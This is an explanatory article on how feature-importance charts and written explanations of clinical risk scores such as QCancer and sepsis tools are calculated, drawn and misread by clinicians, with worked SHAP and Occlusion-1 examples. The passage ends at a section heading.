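# Do feature-importance charts and written explanations help clinicians understand risk predictions?

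## Risk scores, two kinds of explanation, and what it means to understand them

A risk prediction model turns a patient's data into a probability or score for an outcome such as sepsis, cancer or death. Hospitals and general practices use these models to decide which patients to refer, monitor or see first. Most models output only a number, so developers often add an explanation. This is usually a bar chart showing which patient data raised or lowered the number, and increasingly a paragraph of text.

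*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical case. Joyce Acorn, a fictitious patient, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She sees her general practitioner because she has had indigestion for a month, has difficulty swallowing and has lost her appetite. The screen shows a 31.90% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet), calculated by QCancer, a British regression tool. UK guidelines set the threshold for referral at 3%.

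Under the score is a bar chart of six features, which are items of patient data that the model uses. Red bars mark features that raised the risk. A text version gives the same reasons in words. For example, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". Each participant in the experiment saw either the chart or the text. An experiment like this, in which people judge written or simulated cases, is called a vignette study. The table combines the content of both versions, and its last column is calculated by subtracting from 31.90%.

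| Feature | Joyce Acorn | Baseline patient | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Predicted risk with this feature alone at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | yes | no | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age | 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | yes | no | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Smoking | heavy | non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index | 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

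The software measures each contribution against a baseline patient, here a healthy 40-year-old woman who has never had any of the symptoms. Other systems use an average over many patients.

### Why the score comes without reasons

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, covers diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether it will occur. Researchers build both from past records. *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2025) describes diagnostic cancer models fitted to the records of 7.46 million adults in England. The inputs include age, smoking, family history and symptoms, and one version adds common blood tests. Separate equations for men and women give the probability of 15 types of cancer. The paper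 also reports tests of the models on more than five million other patients across the UK.

Fitting such a model means finding a weight for every feature so that the predicted probabilities match the patients' recorded outcomes. For a new patient, the software multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. This calculation doesn't give a reason for the prediction. The weights are the same for every patient, and they are on a logarithmic scale that few people can read at a glance. They also reflect which features were associated with cancer, and those features may not cause it.

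Converting to a probability adds another difficulty, because the effect of one feature then depends on all the others. In Joyce's table, her age, smoking, indigestion and poor appetite together give a risk of 1.1% without the trouble swallowing and 31.9% with it.

Regression models are easier to understand because a reader can inspect their weights. Many newer models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and have no short list of weights to inspect. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 clinical studies and found that tree ensembles with SHAP, a method for explaining them, were the most common combination for tabular health records. Only a minority of the papers reported any validation involving clinicians.

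### Two kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature-importance chart. It plots feature attributions, which give one number per feature for how much that feature moved this prediction under a stated rule. Joyce's table uses Occlusion-1 values, which measure how much the prediction changes when one feature alone is reset to its baseline. A SHAP value is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the features to the baseline. For Joyce, the two rules pick out the same six features but give them markedly different numbers.

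A natural-language explanation gives reasons in a sentence or paragraph. Joyce's comes from a template in which the software inserts each number into a fixed phrase, so the text is exactly as accurate as the numbers. A language model that writes its own paragraph has more freedom and might add that smoking damages the lining of the gullet, which is medically correct but not part of QCancer's calculation.

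That difference is between faithfulness, how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility, how convincing it sounds to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test the two separately. They imagine a program that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the classifier when it is right and perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier worked. Better performance therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Readers' opinions cannot show it either, because people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model.

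Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, suggest removing a feature that the explanation ranks high and checking whether the prediction changes substantially. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation is perfectly faithful, because anything simpler than the model leaves something out. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

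Clinicians' trust in a model is also distinct from their reliance on it. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) applies their distinction to AI explanations. Clinicians can report their trust on a questionnaire, and an observer can record their reliance, which is how far their decisions follow the model. A doctor may doubt a score and still have to act on it.

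*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Only 22 of the 729 search results in the review measured this with objective metrics, and 20 of those 22 studies tested novices, so these concepts have rarely been tested with experts.

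It is also harder to tell when a risk score is incorrect. A score is wrong when it differs from the actual frequency of cancer among similar patients, either because the model is badly calibrated for that group or because the input data were mistaken or incomplete. If Joyce turns out not to have cancer, that does not make her score of 31.90% wrong, since about two in three patients with that score should not have it.

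### Five things that "understanding" can mean

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding as a set of abilities, because researchers can test abilities. These range from recognising what an output refers to, through judging and predicting outputs, to designing the system. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures in 32 experimental papers and found that they covered only three things: what the model will predict, where it errs, and what the right answer is. For a clinician with a risk score, these lists reduce to five abilities.

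The most basic kind of understanding is reading the display correctly, such as seeing that red means higher risk and that the longest bar belongs to difficulty swallowing. Rago and colleagues checked this by asking participants to name the most important feature. Speith and colleagues point out that this ability alone is enough for someone to follow a system's recommendations.

Knowing what the numbers mean is harder. Rago and colleagues offered four descriptions of a feature's percentage, and one of the wrong ones was the feature's share of the predicted risk. That reading is natural, but it can't be right, because Joyce's five risk-raising features add up to more than 110 points, over three times her total risk. A question like this, with a right answer, measures objective comprehension, while asking readers how well they think they understood measures perceived comprehension. The two may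 not agree.

Predicting the model's output for a different patient requires still more understanding. The table shows that a woman like Joyce except that she never smoked would score 14.2%. It doesn't show the score for a woman who also has no indigestion, because subtracting both contributions from 31.9% gives a negative risk. A clinician who knows exactly what each number means may still be unable to predict the model's output when two factors change.

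A clinician can read the chart correctly and still not notice that the model is wrong. Suppose Joyce's doctor mentions her trouble swallowing in the free-text notes but never enters it as a symptom. The documentation for Skyline's *Oesophagogastric Cancer Calculator*, a tool for clinicians, specifies that the software assumes any symptom not entered is absent. Joyce's score would then be the 1.1% in the top row of the table, well below the referral threshold. The chart would accurately show how the model reached that score, with bars for age, smoking and indigestion but none for difficulty swallowing, because a feature at its baseline value contributes zero. The doctor could read every bar correctly, name the largest, explain who the baseline patient is, and still send Joyce home. To catch the error, the doctor would have to remember what Joyce had said a few minutes earlier.

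Chen and colleagues make the general argument that most explanations are derived from the model alone and so contain no information about the truth, while an error is a mismatch between the model and the truth. They prove that, without assumptions about what people already know about the task, people may learn from explanations how the model behaves but cannot get better at understanding where it errs. In practice, an explanation can help someone find an error only if they have knowledge that the model lacks. The main analysis assumes that each case has one correct label, which does not quite fit a probability of cancer, though they say the framework can also be read probabilistically.

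Finally, clinicians may decide better, meaning that they refer the patients who need it and not the others. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. Neither guarantees the other. Clinicians who follow an accurate model without looking at the chart may decide better without understanding the prediction, and Raees and Papangelis do not consider that appropriate reliance.

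### What clinicians asked for

Much of the case for explanations rests on what clinicians say they want, and an early, influential study of this was small. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for 45 to 60 minutes each. Half of the ten were residents. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

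The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues in light of the model's prediction. To do that, they wanted to know which features the score was based on, and they wanted those features to be clinically relevant and consistent with evidence-based practice. One junior intensive-care clinician said that a score without an explanation is still usable but carries less weight in the final decision. A senior emergency clinician said that when a model departs from the current protocol for no known reason, "we are going to be nervous".

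The clinicians also regarded a certainty score as a form of explanation. They wanted to know what the model had not taken into account, such as part of the patient's history, and would tolerate inaccuracy if the reason for it was clear. Examples of similar patients, a popular idea among developers, did not appeal to them under time pressure. Tonekaboni and colleagues also warned against highlighting a feature such as age when it makes no difference to what the clinician does next.

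These wishes can conflict. The clinicians wanted to compare the model's features with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed, and that could help them catch errors. But they also wanted features that match medical evidence and are easy to defend to a colleague, and a list could meet those requirements without showing how the model works. One line in Joyce's table, where a higher body mass index lowers her risk, is hard to justify but may be the one most worth checking.

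In the interviews, clinicians described what they expected of tools they were imagining rather than using. They were a convenience sample of people who already knew something about machine learning. Developers have still treated their answers as design requirements, and Bakumenko and colleagues map their 2025 design principles onto them item by item.

Later interviews partly confirm this demand. In the systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, 14 of 16 qualitative articles stressed the need for explanations produced after the prediction. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one heart-failure score. Most preferred the SHAP chart, but no single method met all their needs.

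Other clinicians care less about explanations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, found that most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One said that in practice they wanted to know less because they were already overwhelmed.

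*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the difference. The seven doctors and seven nurses interviewed in Australian intensive care valued explanations most while a tool was new, and less once they had watched it perform. They also saw pairs of explanations that disagreed about the same alert, which bothered them little as long as the alert was correct. Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to a false alarm with a convincing chart beside it.

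## Calculating how much each patient feature contributed

Two explanations of the same alert can disagree, as the intensive-care staff in Australia noticed, even when the software has calculated both correctly. Developers can choose among several reasonable rules for calculating how much a feature contributed to a prediction, and the rules give different numbers. Under most of these rules, the software replaces some of the patient's values with those of the baseline patient, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes.

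### The two formulas

Let M be the number of features and S any set of them. Let f(S) be the risk the model predicts when the features in S have the patient's values and all others have baseline values. Then f(S) is the baseline patient's predicted risk when S is empty, and the patient's own predicted risk when S contains all M features.

The Occlusion-1 value compares two runs of the model:

> Occlusion-1 value of feature *i* = f(all features) − f(all features except *i*)

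The SHAP value uses every possible set:

> SHAP value of feature *i* = the sum, over all sets S without *i*, of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with *i*) − f(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The square bracket holds the change in predicted risk when feature *i* joins the features in S. Suppose the software starts from the baseline patient and changes the features to the patient's values one at a time. M features can go in M! orders, and the fraction weights the change in risk by the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The SHAP value is therefore the feature's average effect over all orders. *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (2021), a study of intensive-care records, uses the same formula but starts from the model's average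 prediction over its training data instead of one baseline patient.

The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Its main justification is a uniqueness result. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), it is the only attribution rule with all of these properties:

- The values add up to the gap between the patient and the baseline.
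- Two features that have the same effect in every set get the same value.
- A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two.

Occlusion-1 values have the same properties, except that they need not add up to the gap.

SHAP takes much more computation than Occlusion-1. QCancer's gastro-oesophageal model has 15 features, which make 32,768 possible sets of features for SHAP to consider, while Occlusion-1 needs only 16 runs of the model. For this reason, Rago and colleagues left SHAP as an optional extra in their online QCancer tool. An algorithm called TreeSHAP finds exact values quickly for tree ensembles, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). For other models, developers often use KernelSHAP, which tries a random sample of the sets.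 Running it twice on the same patient gives slightly different values (*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 2026), so a developer should repeat the calculation before interpreting a small difference between two bars.

### A case with two features

Suppose a model uses only age and difficulty swallowing, and the baseline patient is 40 with no symptoms. The patient is 65 and has difficulty swallowing. The model gives these four risks:

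| Features set to the patient's values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline patient) | 2% |
| Difficulty swallowing only | 10% |
| Age 65 only | 6% |
| Both | 30% |

Two features can be added in two orders. If swallowing comes first, it raises the risk from 2% to 10%, or 8 percentage points, and age then adds 20. If age comes first, it adds 4 points, and swallowing then adds 24. The SHAP value for swallowing is the average of 8 and 24, or 16 points. For age, it is the average of 20 and 4, or 12 points. The two values add up to 28 points, the gap between 2% and 30%.

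Occlusion-1 uses only the last step in each order. Without the swallowing problem, the risk would fall from 30% to 6%, so swallowing gets 24 points. Without the age difference, it would fall to 10%, so age gets 20 points. These add up to 44 points, although the gap is only 28.

The difference comes from how the rules treat the combined effect. Swallowing alone adds 8 points and age alone adds 4, so if the effects added up, the risk would be 14%. The model predicts 30%, which leaves 16 points that appear only when both features are present. SHAP splits those 16 points equally between the two features, while Occlusion-1 gives all 16 to each and so counts them twice.

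The model does not require an equal split. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) treats it as one convention among several and proposes dividing the combined effect according to how the prediction changes as the features move from their baseline values to the patient's. SHAP's 16 and 12 are also harder to interpret than they look, because neither is the difference between any two risks in the table, whereas an Occlusion-1 value always is.

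### The same case on the log-odds scale

Many regression models add up their features on a logarithmic scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 30% risk has odds of 30/70, or 0.43. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In log-odds, the four risks in the table are −3.89 for the baseline, −2.20 for swallowing alone, −2.75 for age alone and −0.85 for both.

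The same averaging now gives SHAP values of about 1.80 for swallowing and 1.25 for age, which add up to the gap of 3.04, apart from rounding. Occlusion-1 gives similar values, 1.90 and 1.35. The combined effect has almost disappeared, falling from 16 of the 28 points to 0.21 of 3.04. Most of the apparent interaction between age and swallowing came from the conversion to a probability, which compresses changes near 0% and stretches them in the middle of the range.

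Readers need to know the scale because the same log-odds contribution can correspond to very different changes in risk. Adding 1.80 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about six, which raises a patient's risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from 50% to 86%. A reader who saw a bar labelled "1.80" with no unit could easily mistake it for 1.8 percentage points and dismiss it.

Percentage points are easier to use in a decision than log-odds, since referral thresholds such as 3% are also probabilities. Log-odds, however, match how a regression model works. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that different attribution methods give the same answer for an additive model, and a logistic regression is additive only in log-odds. Showing how many times each feature multiplies the odds is a compromise, but readers may take "six times the odds" to mean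 six times the risk. That is roughly right for a patient at 2% risk, but a patient at 30% would rise only to 72%.

### Misreading Joyce Acorn's numbers

Joyce's six Occlusion-1 values add up to 108.4 points, far more than her total risk, because each symptom gets full credit for effects that it shares with her age and her other symptoms. The values of 24 and 20 added up to more than 28 for the same reason.

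The text version can be misread in a different way. Its statement that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" would ordinarily mean a relative increase. A reader who takes it that way will calculate that Joyce's risk without the symptom would be about 24%, because 24.4% increased by 30.8% gives 31.9%. The model's figure is 1.1%, which is below the referral threshold, while 24% is eight times the threshold. Writing "30.8 percentage points, from 1.1% to 31.9%" would remove the ambiguity.

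Removing a feature can't reduce the risk below zero, so no Occlusion-1 value in Joyce's case can exceed 31.9 points, and the strongest features cluster just below that limit. Readers may also conclude that swallowing and age matter about equally, since their bars are 30.8 and 28.7 points long, but converting the same six values to log-odds separates the strongest features.

| Feature | Occlusion-1 value (points) | Occlusion-1 value (log-odds) | Multiplies the odds by |
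|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 | +3.73 | 42 |
| Age 65 | +28.7 | +2.67 | 14 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 | +1.46 | 4.3 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 | +1.04 | 2.8 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 | +0.59 | 1.8 |
| Body mass index 30.6 | −2.2 | −0.10 | 0.9 |

Difficulty swallowing now has three times the effect of age on the odds. If QCancer adds its features in log-odds, as a plain logistic regression does, the six log-odds values also add up correctly, and the baseline patient's risk works out to about 4 in 100,000. SHAP would then have to divide nearly all of Joyce's 31.9% risk among the six features.

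### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline patient in the two-feature case is a healthy 65-year-old instead of the 40-year-old, the baseline risk is 6%, age contributes nothing, and both rules assign the whole 24-point gap to swallowing. The chart then has one bar instead of two, even though the patient and the model haven't changed.

A young, healthy baseline patient is easy to describe, and any symptom the patient being assessed doesn't have contributes exactly zero. But with this baseline, nearly every older patient's chart has a long bar for age, even when age makes no difference to what the clinician does next. Using a baseline patient of the same age and sex avoids this, but then the chart doesn't show that age accounts for much of the risk.

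The other common starting point is the average risk across many patients. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which accounts for the 5-point difference. Starting from the average is useful when a clinician already knows the average risk. But the guide warns that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case, and the average also varies between hospitals.

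With an average baseline, even a symptom the patient does not have contributes to the prediction. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the patient's value minus the average. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has difficulty swallowing and the symptom's weight is 3.73 in log-odds. Its SHAP value is +3.69 for a patient with the symptom and −0.04 for one without it. If the doctor forgot to enter the symptom, its bar would be nearly invisible and probably left off the chart.

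Sarpong and Commey argue that contributions should depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They object only when researchers present one answer as the true one or don't state which baseline they used.

### Correlated features

Joyce is 177 cm tall and weighs 96 kg, so her body mass index is 30.6. Suppose a model used both weight and body mass index. To isolate the contribution of body mass index, a version of SHAP called interventional SHAP would set it to 25 and leave her weight at 96 kg, a combination possible only for someone 196 cm tall. The training data would include few such people, so the model's prediction for this invented patient would be unreliable, and the explanation would be based partly on that prediction.

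The alternative is conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP. It averages the model's predictions over real patients who share the known values, instead of inserting baseline values. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which is hard. It can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses a patient's haemoglobin but ignores the haematocrit, another blood measure that rises and falls with it. If the prediction is 8 points above average, interventional SHAP gives 8 points to haemoglobin and none to haematocrit. If the two results always move together, conditional SHAP gives 4 points to each, because knowing either one leads to the same average prediction as knowing both.

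Interventional SHAP is better for a clinician who wants to know which inputs the model used, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it as the default for tabular data. They suggest discussing conditional SHAP when features are inherently linked, for example when one is calculated from another. A developer can also group related features into one bar, which loses detail but avoids dividing the credit between them.

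Correlated features cause another problem when developers retrain a model. If two features carry nearly the same information, the retrained model may rely on either one, depending partly on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of every feature can then be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over 25 or more separately trained models reduced ranking reversals to under 1%, with interchangeable features shown as ties.

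Their results concern a feature's overall importance across patients, so they don't show how often one patient's chart would change. Averaging a single patient's SHAP values across models gives values that no longer describe any one of the models. A hospital could solve this by also averaging the models' predictions, because the SHAP values for the averaged prediction are the averages of the separate models' values, provided that all the models use the same scale and baseline. Attributions can differ between types of model as well as between retrained versions of one model, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that this can happen even when the different types agree in their predictions.

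### How many features to show

Rago and colleagues displayed the six features with the largest values. Joyce differs from the baseline woman in six features, so her chart shows them all, but the chart of a patient who differed in eight would omit two. Medical researchers rarely justify the number of features they show. *CLE-SH* (2024), which examined SHAP charts in recent medical papers, found that only 15% of those that left features out had used a selection method. Most just showed 10, 15 or 20 features.

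A short list suits a clinician with little time, but a longer one makes it easier to notice that something is missing or wrong. With SHAP, the developer can add up the values of the hidden features and show the total as one extra bar, so the chart still accounts for the whole gap. This doesn't work with Occlusion-1 because its values don't necessarily add up to the gap.

### Conclusions that a contribution does not support

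A feature's contribution shows that the model used the feature, not that the feature and the disease are causally linked. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from the UK's Causality in Healthcare AI Hub (CHAI), describes a model that flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading feature. A clinician may conclude that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure, which may be true, but the contribution doesn't establish it. The article also describes a brain-scan model that correctly detected a tumour by relying on the patient's eyeball.

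A feature can contribute a lot to a prediction even when it has no connection with the disease. Suppose one of a hospital's two laboratory machines gives readings that are slightly too high. A good model will learn to correct for this, so the machine used will appear on the chart as a contributing feature.

A feature's contribution does not show that changing the feature would lower the patient's risk. If a doctor treated Joyce's difficulty swallowing and recorded that it had gone, her score would fall from 31.9% to 1.1%, but any tumour would still be there, because in this case the disease produces the symptom. Likewise, her negative bar for body mass index is no reason to advise her to gain weight. Rago and colleagues describe Occlusion-1 values as an actionable set of changes to the input. That is accurate for the input, but knowing whether a change to the patient would have the same effect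 requires evidence about causes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about SHAP, whose contributions doctors can easily mistake for a guide to what will happen if they act on a feature.

SHAP values don't show whether a prediction is right, because they add up to the gap between the prediction and the model's baseline even when the prediction is wrong. If only 10% of patients like the one in the two-feature case actually had cancer, the model's 30% would be three times the true rate. The chart would still show contributions of 16 and 12 points, adding up to 28.

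### The impossibility theorems

A chart can show that a patient's temperature raised the risk without showing whether a slightly higher temperature would raise it further, though clinicians will probably assume that it would. Suppose two models use temperature as their only feature, the baseline is 37°C and the patient's temperature is 39°C. In model A, the risk rises steadily from 10% at 37°C to 20% at 39°C and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 10% at 37°C to 30% at 38.5°C, then falls to 20% at 39°C and keeps falling. Because temperature is the only feature, any method whose contributions add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline risk must give it 10 percentage points in both models. The two charts are therefore identical, although another 0.1°C would raise the risk in model A and lower it in model B.

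Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalized this idea in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). Their result applies to every method that is complete, meaning that the values add up to the gap, and linear, meaning that the values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model. SHAP is both. Completeness fixes the value in a one-feature model like the one above, and linearity extends the argument to models that add up many such curves. For moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, they prove that inferring the model's behaviour from these values can be no better than random guessing. In their experiments, the methods performed close to random guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs.

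Defenders can reply that the theorem applies only to models whose score can switch between rising and falling as a feature moves from its baseline value to the patient's. A linear model can't do that, so if a high value contributes positively, a still higher value would raise the score. The objection therefore largely doesn't apply to simple regression tools, but it may apply to the tree ensembles common in recent clinical research.

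Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. An ensemble of 100 trees, each four levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree with at most 400 levels. SHAP is therefore informative for the ensemble, but the chart may still rule out very little.

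Günther and colleagues also show that this problem can remain even when SHAP's values are exact. In an additive model, where each feature has its own separate curve, SHAP recovers exactly how far each feature's part of the score is above or below its average. But if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, that number gives no information about the feature's contribution at a nearby value. They consider such explanations reasonable aids for exploring data or finding bugs, but for high-risk decisions they want developers to supply extra information, such as how complex the model is.

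Sarpong and Commey defend the methods more generally, arguing that each failure occurs when people use a method for something it was not designed to do. SHAP divides the gap between two predictions among the patient's features, and it does that correctly for both temperature models. Their defence holds, but the chart is useful for less than many readers assume. A clinician who wants to know the risk at 39.5°C has to enter that temperature into the model and read the new prediction.

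### When methods disagree

Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the feature contributions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently, and LIME's most important feature came eleventh under SHAP.

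Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them considered the numbers from different methods not comparable. The data scientists said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, ranked them in a different order, or showed the same feature raising the risk in one and lowering it in the other. The researchers tested six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreements. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

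Sarpong and Commey reply that most of these comparisons involve methods that calculate different things, so agreement would be surprising. The two-feature case supports them, since 16 and 24 points are both correct values for difficulty swallowing. They propose that the developer first check that both methods explain the same output on the same scale, with the same features, baseline and treatment of absent features, and then measure how much of the difference comes from random sampling. They count a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after those checks.

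This explains most disagreements between methods, but which answer a hospital should display depends on what the clinician wants to know. Occlusion-1 suits someone asking how the score would change if one entry were different, and SHAP suits someone asking how the whole gap between the score and the baseline divides among the features. Clinicians can't run the checks themselves from a finished chart, so they depend on the developer to state the rule, the baseline and the unit beside the bars.

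## Drawing the chart and checking that clinicians read it correctly

A developer can chart the same feature contributions in several ways, and each chart can mislead clinicians in a different way. Suppose a sepsis model predicts an average risk of 10% across its training patients and 27% for one new patient. Four features account for the 17-point difference, including C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation.

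| Feature | Patient's value | SHAP value (percentage points) | Bar in a waterfall chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 28 breaths a minute | +9 | 18% to 27% |
| C-reactive protein | 140 mg/L | +7 | 11% to 18% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 mmHg | +4 | 7% to 11% |
| Age | 34 | −3 | 10% to 7% |

### Four charts of one prediction

In a ranked bar chart, like the one for Joyce Acorn, each feature has a bar that starts at zero. The bar usually goes to the right in red if the feature raised the risk and to the left in blue if it lowered it, and the longest bar is at the top. The axis shows the change in risk, and neither 10% nor 27% appears on it. From the bars alone, a reader can see that respiratory rate mattered most but not whether the patient is at high risk.

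A waterfall chart shows risk on its axis. The lowest bar starts at the baseline of 10% and runs back to 7% because the patient is young. Each bar above it starts where the previous one ended, and the top bar ends at 27%. Readers can see the whole gap between the baseline and the final risk, and check that the bars add up to it.

However, the running totals look like predictions. The respiratory-rate bar starts at 18%, so a clinician could easily conclude that the model would predict an 18% risk for this patient if the respiratory rate were normal. But SHAP values are averages, so 18% need not be the model's output for any input. Waterfalls also work only for contributions that add up to the gap between the starting value and the prediction. If a developer drew Joyce's six Occlusion-1 values this way, the last bar would end at a cancer risk of 108%.

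A force plot compresses the waterfall into one horizontal strip, with red segments on the left and blue segments on the right, meeting at the prediction. For the sepsis patient, red would cover 7% to 27% and blue 27% to 30%. Only the meeting point and the segment lengths are meaningful. The ends of the strip, at 7% and 30%, don't correspond to anything about the patient, and the baseline mark at 10% falls inside the blood-pressure segment. The strip fits easily beside a score. The web tool in *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis*, for patients with bleeding in the brain, draws one as soon as the user enters a patient's data.

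All three charts describe one prediction at one time. A heatmap over time has a row for each feature and a column for each hour, and each cell's colour shows how much that feature raised or lowered the predicted risk in that hour. It can show, for example, that respiratory rate began to raise the risk several hours before blood pressure did. Readers lose some precision, because people compare lengths more accurately than shades.

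Clinicians who follow the research literature may be more used to charts that summarize a whole dataset. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that used some explanation method. Most ranked features across all patients and did not explain individual predictions in a way that could guide action.

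### What the colours and numbers stand for

One common chart of a whole dataset is the beeswarm plot, which shows each patient as a dot in every feature's row. A dot's horizontal position shows whether the feature raised or lowered the risk, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low or high. In *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of appendicitis, the colours run from purple for low values to yellow for high ones. In a force plot, red means that the feature raised the risk, whatever its value, so a dangerously low blood pressure would be purple in that study's beeswarm plot but red in a force plot.

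Laboratory reports have a third convention, in which red marks an abnormal result. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a test made by Prenosis, follows it. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample report with out-of-range values in red and an arrow pointing up or down.

The conventions can conflict on a single screen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary for the test, republished by Innolitics, includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92 out of 100. One list shows the parameters that increased the risk of sepsis, starting with respiratory rate and systolic blood pressure. The white cell count is in a second list, of parameters that decreased the risk, even though the screen also flags it as out of range at 11.5 billion cells per litre.

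Both labels can be correct. The flag compares the patient with healthy people, while the SHAP value compares the patient with the tool's baseline, the mean score in its training data. Prenosis designed the test for patients already suspected of having a serious infection, and among them a white cell count just above normal may well be a good sign. A clinician who doesn't know about the baseline is more likely to think the software is wrong.

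Numbers without units cause similar trouble. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive-care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, of which SHAP attributed +0.31 to the ratio of C-reactive protein to albumin. If the 0.31 is part of the score, it means 31 percentage points, not 31% of the patient's risk, which would be 26 points. If it is in log-odds, it means only that the odds rose by about a third. Rago and colleagues found that readers could not reliably say what such a percentage meant even with a percent sign.

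The total also needs a unit. The FDA warns in its summary that an ImmunoScore of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. In the validation study of 746 patients, 69.7% of those in the top category (scores of 87.2 or more) had sepsis. The SHAP values add up to the score, so they are also in score points, and labelling them as percentages would encourage clinicians to misread the score as a probability.

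Readers can also make too much of the order of the bars. The ImmunoScore software estimates each SHAP value from 100 rounds of random simulation. Prenosis tested how reproducible the values were on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The ten most important features scored above 0.90 and the rest above 0.75, except for temperature, which scored above 0.5. The sample screen lists temperature fifth among the parameters that increased the risk, but readers should not take that position too literally.

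### Thirty clinicians and a sepsis test

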